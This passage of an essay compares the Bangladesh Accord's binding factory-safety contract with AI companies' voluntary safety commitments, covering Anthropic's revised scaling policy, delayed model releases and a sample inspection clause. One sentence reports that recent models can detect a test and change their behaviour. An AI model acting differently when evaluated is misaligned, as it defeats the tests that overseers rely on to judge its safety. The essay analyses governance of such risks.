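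The unions and their allies replied that the programme worked because the owners did not control it. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* argues that inspectors could work only if employers could not interfere, and adds that the Accord was committed to upholding Bangladesh's own safety standards. The unions had accepted that a national body should take over eventually. Under the 2018 Accord, which brands began signing in June 2017, the programme would run until May 2021 unless a monitoring committee unanimously agreed that a national regulator was ready. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) lists the committee's members as brands, unions, the main factory owners' association, the ILO and the government.

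The owners' complaint about cost seems the stronger of the two. Brands that wanted safer buildings while paying less for clothes were asking owners to cover the added cost. As for the other complaint, companies are entitled to choose which factories to buy from, even when they choose together, and the state's own inspectorate had failed to prevent Rana Plaza.

Smart Jeans, a supplier that the Accord had cut off from signatory brands, brought a case in Bangladesh's High Court, which ordered the Accord to stop operating in the country after 30 November 2018. Appeal judges postponed the closure several times. Clean Clothes Campaign writes that the government of Sheikh Hasina, then prime minister, backed the owners who opposed the Accord and threatened to shut the programme down. The unions could not use Article 5 against the government or the owners, because neither had signed the contract.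 They could pursue a brand through the courts of its home country, but engineers could not inspect a factory in Dhaka if Bangladesh would not let them operate.

In May 2019 the Accord's Steering Committee agreed to hand its work in Bangladesh to a new body, the RSC, and the appeal judges accepted the deal. The RSC took over in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners govern it together, so owners now help run the body that inspects their factories. Leaders of the owners' association appointed the owners' representatives.

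Repair rates did not collapse after the handover, which counts against the worst fears about the RSC. But an average across more than 1,700 factories would not show whether inspectors had become more lenient with particular owners. The complaints process shows more clearly how the RSC can limit what brands and unions agree. In November 2025 the International Accord announced that workers would soon be able to complain about wages, overtime and severance pay as well as safety. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold, and it was to go ahead in phases under a plan approved by the RSC's board. The International Accord says the plan is meant to ensure readiness and prevent duplication. Factory owners may not have caused the delay, but under the 2013 Accord they would have had no vote on the expansion.

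Brands still owe their duties to the unions under a binding contract, but their main duty is to require the repairs that the RSC's inspectors order. If the inspectors ordered fewer repairs, the brands would have less to enforce and the unions would have less to sue over.

### Renewal and expansion

The contract also expires. The parties have replaced it three times so far, and brands can decline to sign each new version.

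| Agreement | Term | Brands | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 Accord | May 2013 to May 2018 | 220 by July 2015 | – |
| 2018 Accord | June 2018 to May 2021 | nearly 200 | Clearer arbitration clause and a planned handover |
| 2021 International Accord | September 2021 to October 2023 | – | Promise to start a programme in another country |
| 2023 International Accord | November 2023, for three years, then three more automatically | 300 by September 2026 | Separate agreement for each country |

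The parties extended the 2018 Accord by three months in 2021 because they had not finished negotiating its successor. The new agreement left inspections in Bangladesh to the RSC but kept the brands' commitments legally binding. It also committed the signatories to start a safety programme in at least one other country (International Accord, 2022).

Brands and unions chose to extend the contract to Pakistan, where a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi had killed more than 250 people in September 2012, seven months before Rana Plaza. They did not sign the Pakistan Accord until January 2023, so the contract has spread slowly even to a country with a factory disaster of its own. In February 2026 the parties agreed to sign the Pakistan Accord again.

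Since November 2023, there has been a framework agreement with a separate binding agreement for each country. A brand signs the framework and then the country agreements it chooses to join (International Accord, 2023). In September 2026 there were 300 signatories, the most any version has had. According to the International Accord, they have headquarters in 26 countries and buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers. The number of brands bound in Bangladesh is a separate count, which stood at 201 in August 2024.

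The framework renews automatically for a second three-year term, but this renewal does not settle what happens in Bangladesh. In April 2026, the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate an extension of the Bangladesh agreement beyond 31 December 2026. A brand that does not sign the next version will have no duty under it to make its suppliers finish their repairs, even if those suppliers are years behind schedule.

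## The Accord compared with AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

AI companies' safety promises have mostly been voluntary commitments, like those clothing brands made before 2013.

### What the companies promised

The White House secured the first major set of promises in 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed up in July and eight more in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight commitments, including to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, report publicly on their models' abilities and safety, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

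At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. Anthropic had already published such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones within months.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only where the documents showed that the company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI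 scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models. But the scores could also be too generous, because they rest entirely on what companies published about themselves. The Accord's engineers could check factories' reports of repairs, and found that many were wrong, but nobody had the right to make a similar check on the AI companies.

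### A promise withdrawn, and two cases of restraint

Anthropic's first policy contained a much stronger promise than the White House commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The October 2024 version still included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

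Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) describes a collective action problem much like the one that kept brands from paying for repairs alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

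Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It could not tell from its tests whether some models had crossed its danger thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. These difficulties are serious, but Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and careless rivals do not, had not yet arisen. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, though, so it had kept the right to withdraw the promise.

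The new policy still includes some conditional promises. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its frontier competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their safeguards and delay its own models until it has done so. The 2012 memorandum on factory safety was also conditional, since it was to take effect only once four major buyers had joined. Anyone could check that condition by counting signatures, while Anthropic judges for itself whether its own condition is met.

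Companies have also withheld models when nobody could compel them to. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

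Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

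Both companies probably gave something up through these decisions, which are good evidence that voluntary restraint can be real. Binding commitments do not guarantee better behaviour, since most factories under the Accord missed their deadlines. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to stop and could choose when to start again. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. A company that is falling behind may be less willing to do so.

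### How the terms differ

The AI safety literature discussed the Accord before AI companies made any of these promises. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a paper that surveys private regulation, Clark and Hadfield (2020) cite it as an example of companies voluntarily choosing standards and making them enforceable by contract. They note that the Accord went beyond the Alliance by allowing arbitration and giving unions seats on its governing board. They did not compare its terms with any AI company's commitments.

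| | 2013 Accord | White House commitments | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a claim | Signatory unions and brands | Nobody | Nobody outside; staff can report breaches internally |
| Who inspects | An inspector chosen by brands and unions together | The company, plus outside testers | The company, plus outside reviewers in some cases |
| What the public sees | A report on each factory within six weeks, with any repair plan | Reports on abilities, limits and safety tests | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions |
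| Who pays | Brands for inspections, mostly factory owners for repairs | The company | The company |
| Who can change the terms | Brands and unions together, until the contract expires | The company | The company's board, after consulting a trust that helps oversee it |

Anthropic does fairly well on publication. It must explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and say so if it has redacted anything. The Accord, by contrast, never published which brand bought from which factory, and the two brands that paid settlements are still anonymous.

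Anthropic's outside reviewers have less power than the Accord's inspector. The company requires an outside review when a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their criticisms, which makes them more independent than most social auditors were. But Anthropic selects them, with the trust's approval, and they cannot stop a release, whereas the Accord's engineers could have a dangerous building evacuated.

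*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability: outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Anthropic's policy meets much of the first requirement and, through outside review, part of the second, but it gives no outside body the power to impose consequences.

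Anthropic can also rewrite its policy quickly. It had published nine versions by July 2026, five of them since February. Some changes made the policy stricter. An April update, for example, gave the trust the power to request an outside review. The Accord's parties, by contrast, have replaced their contract three times in 13 years, and each time the unions had to agree to the new terms.

### A testing promise rewritten as a contract clause

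The White House commitment on red-teaming contains no deadline and does not specify what a company must do if the testers find something dangerous. An Accord-style version might read as follows, with illustrative time limits:

> Before releasing a model more capable than any it has already released, the developer shall give the Inspector full access to the model for at least 45 days. Within 30 days, the Inspector shall report any serious danger to the developer and to the Claimants (a union of AI workers and a consumer organisation). The developer shall not release the model until the Inspector confirms that the developer has corrected the danger. If the developer breaks this clause, either Claimant may take it to arbitration. The arbitrators may order the developer to withdraw the model and to pay for independent testing.

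Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 March. On 31 March the Inspector reports that the model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and the developer releases it on 15 April without fixing the problem. The union could file a claim under the clause the next day, whereas under the White House commitments outsiders could only criticise the company, if they found out at all.

Delay would be a serious problem, however. The Accord's first arbitration took 17 months from filing to settlement, and in that time a newer AI model might replace the one in dispute. The contract would therefore need an emergency arbitrator who could suspend a release within days. Even a suspension that fast would come too late if the developer had published the model's weights, because people would already have copies. Ball (2025) says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial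 Intelligence* that people with access to the weights can often remove a model's safeguards with little computing power.

### Differences that weaken the comparison

The brands that signed the Accord promised to police their suppliers, whereas AI developers would be policing themselves. An AI agreement would therefore be simpler to run, because a developer controls its own models and cannot blame a subcontractor. But companies would be harder to persuade, because they would bear the cost of their own delays. Under the Accord, factory owners bore most of the cost of repairs, and they had not signed it. A closer copy of the Accord would bind the large businesses and governments that buy AI services. Together they could promise to buy only from developers that passed independent inspection, so a developer that failed would risk losing many customers at once. In Bangladesh, the threat of losing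 customers was probably more important than arbitration.

The lack of settled tests for AI is a harder problem. Engineers knew how to check whether a column could carry its load, but Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, which doesn't establish whether the risk is high or low. Slower laboratory trials have also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, which a building cannot do.

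A contract can still be useful without a perfect test. It can require access for inspectors, publication by a fixed date and particular security controls, all of which an arbitrator could check. The Accord left "financially feasible" undefined and still produced two settlements. But vague terms probably favour the company, and a clause that depended on whether a model was "safe" would be very difficult to enforce today.

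Unions were also unusually suitable claimants because they represented the people in danger, had organisations in several countries and had negotiated contracts before. The risks from AI fall on a much less organised public. A contract can give almost any organisation the right to bring a claim, but it is harder to find one with enough money and expertise to use that right and enough influence to make companies grant it. Rival developers have the expertise, but they might be lenient with each other, just as the brand members of the Accord's Steering Committee all sided with an accused brand.

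Antitrust law could limit any pact between rivals, especially one to delay releases. Ball warns that AI companies could break it even by sharing safety information directly with each other, and suggests that a third party pass the information on. An independent inspector could do this and apply the same test to every company, without the companies having to agree on release dates. Some companies want an exemption instead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks. A narrow agreement on inspections is probably easier to defend than a joint slowdown, though the Accord's history cannot settle the legal question.

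### A model of opt-in agreements

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study agreements that companies may refuse but must keep once they join. In the model, two teams race to complete a number of development steps and win a prize. A safe team pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids this cost and moves faster, at speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of losing its winnings in a disaster.

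If the prize is large, the running costs hardly matter. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. The pair does better by being safe when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, so teams that copy successful rivals drift towards unsafe work when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between these two thresholds, competition leads both teams to be unsafe even though both would be better off safe. With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%.

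Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both teams agree. A team that breaks it can be slowed down as punishment, either by the other team, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution. A team that never promised faces no penalty. They find that this arrangement produces more safety between the two thresholds than punishment alone. It also avoids penalising risk-taking where the model counts it as beneficial.

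The result supports the basic design of the Accord, in which joining was voluntary but compliance was mandatory. But the model assumes that teams can tell when a promise has been broken, which AI companies' present commitments make difficult. It also leaves out harm to anyone other than the competitors, since the only effect of a disaster is that the unsafe team loses its winnings. With *s* at 1.5, the model therefore treats unsafe work as the better outcome whenever the risk of disaster is below 33%. That threshold would be much lower if the model counted harm to the public, as any model of Rana Plaza would have to count harm to the workers.

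### Laws, liability and private regulators

Governments can bind companies that would never sign a contract, and some have started to. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework is therefore enforceable, but the company still writes it and can amend it if it publishes the change and a justification. For that reason, SB 53 would probably not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its 2024 promise. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in the policy may not be enforceable under the law.

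The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine these developers a year later, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines could be much larger than SB 53's penalty, and a company cannot escape them by rewriting its own policy. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Neither law gives an outside group anything like the unions' right to start an arbitration over a broken safety promise.

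Amodei has proposed going further. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his principles for legislation include audits, as well as evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators would resemble the Accord's inspectors more closely than anything in Anthropic's own policy does, but they are only a proposal.

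Liability law already applies to AI companies to some extent, but it mostly takes effect after harm has happened. The Rana Plaza victims lost their case against Loblaw partly because the company did not control conditions in its supplier's factory. An AI developer would find that defence harder to use, since it trains the model itself. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injury, and the developer could blame a customer who misused it.

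Ball would use this risk of lawsuits as an incentive. Governments would license and supervise private regulators, and developers could choose to join one. A developer that met the regulator's standards would gain protection from liability when customers misused its models. Clark and Hadfield also want competing private regulators under government supervision, but they would require companies to hire one. Compulsion seems better suited to the problem Anthropic describes, because a careless developer could stay out of Ball's system. Under both proposals, a developer may choose the least demanding regulator, as Loblaw chose the cheaper audit. The Accord was designed to avoid this risk. To limit it, the government would have to be able to spot a lax regulator and remove its licence.
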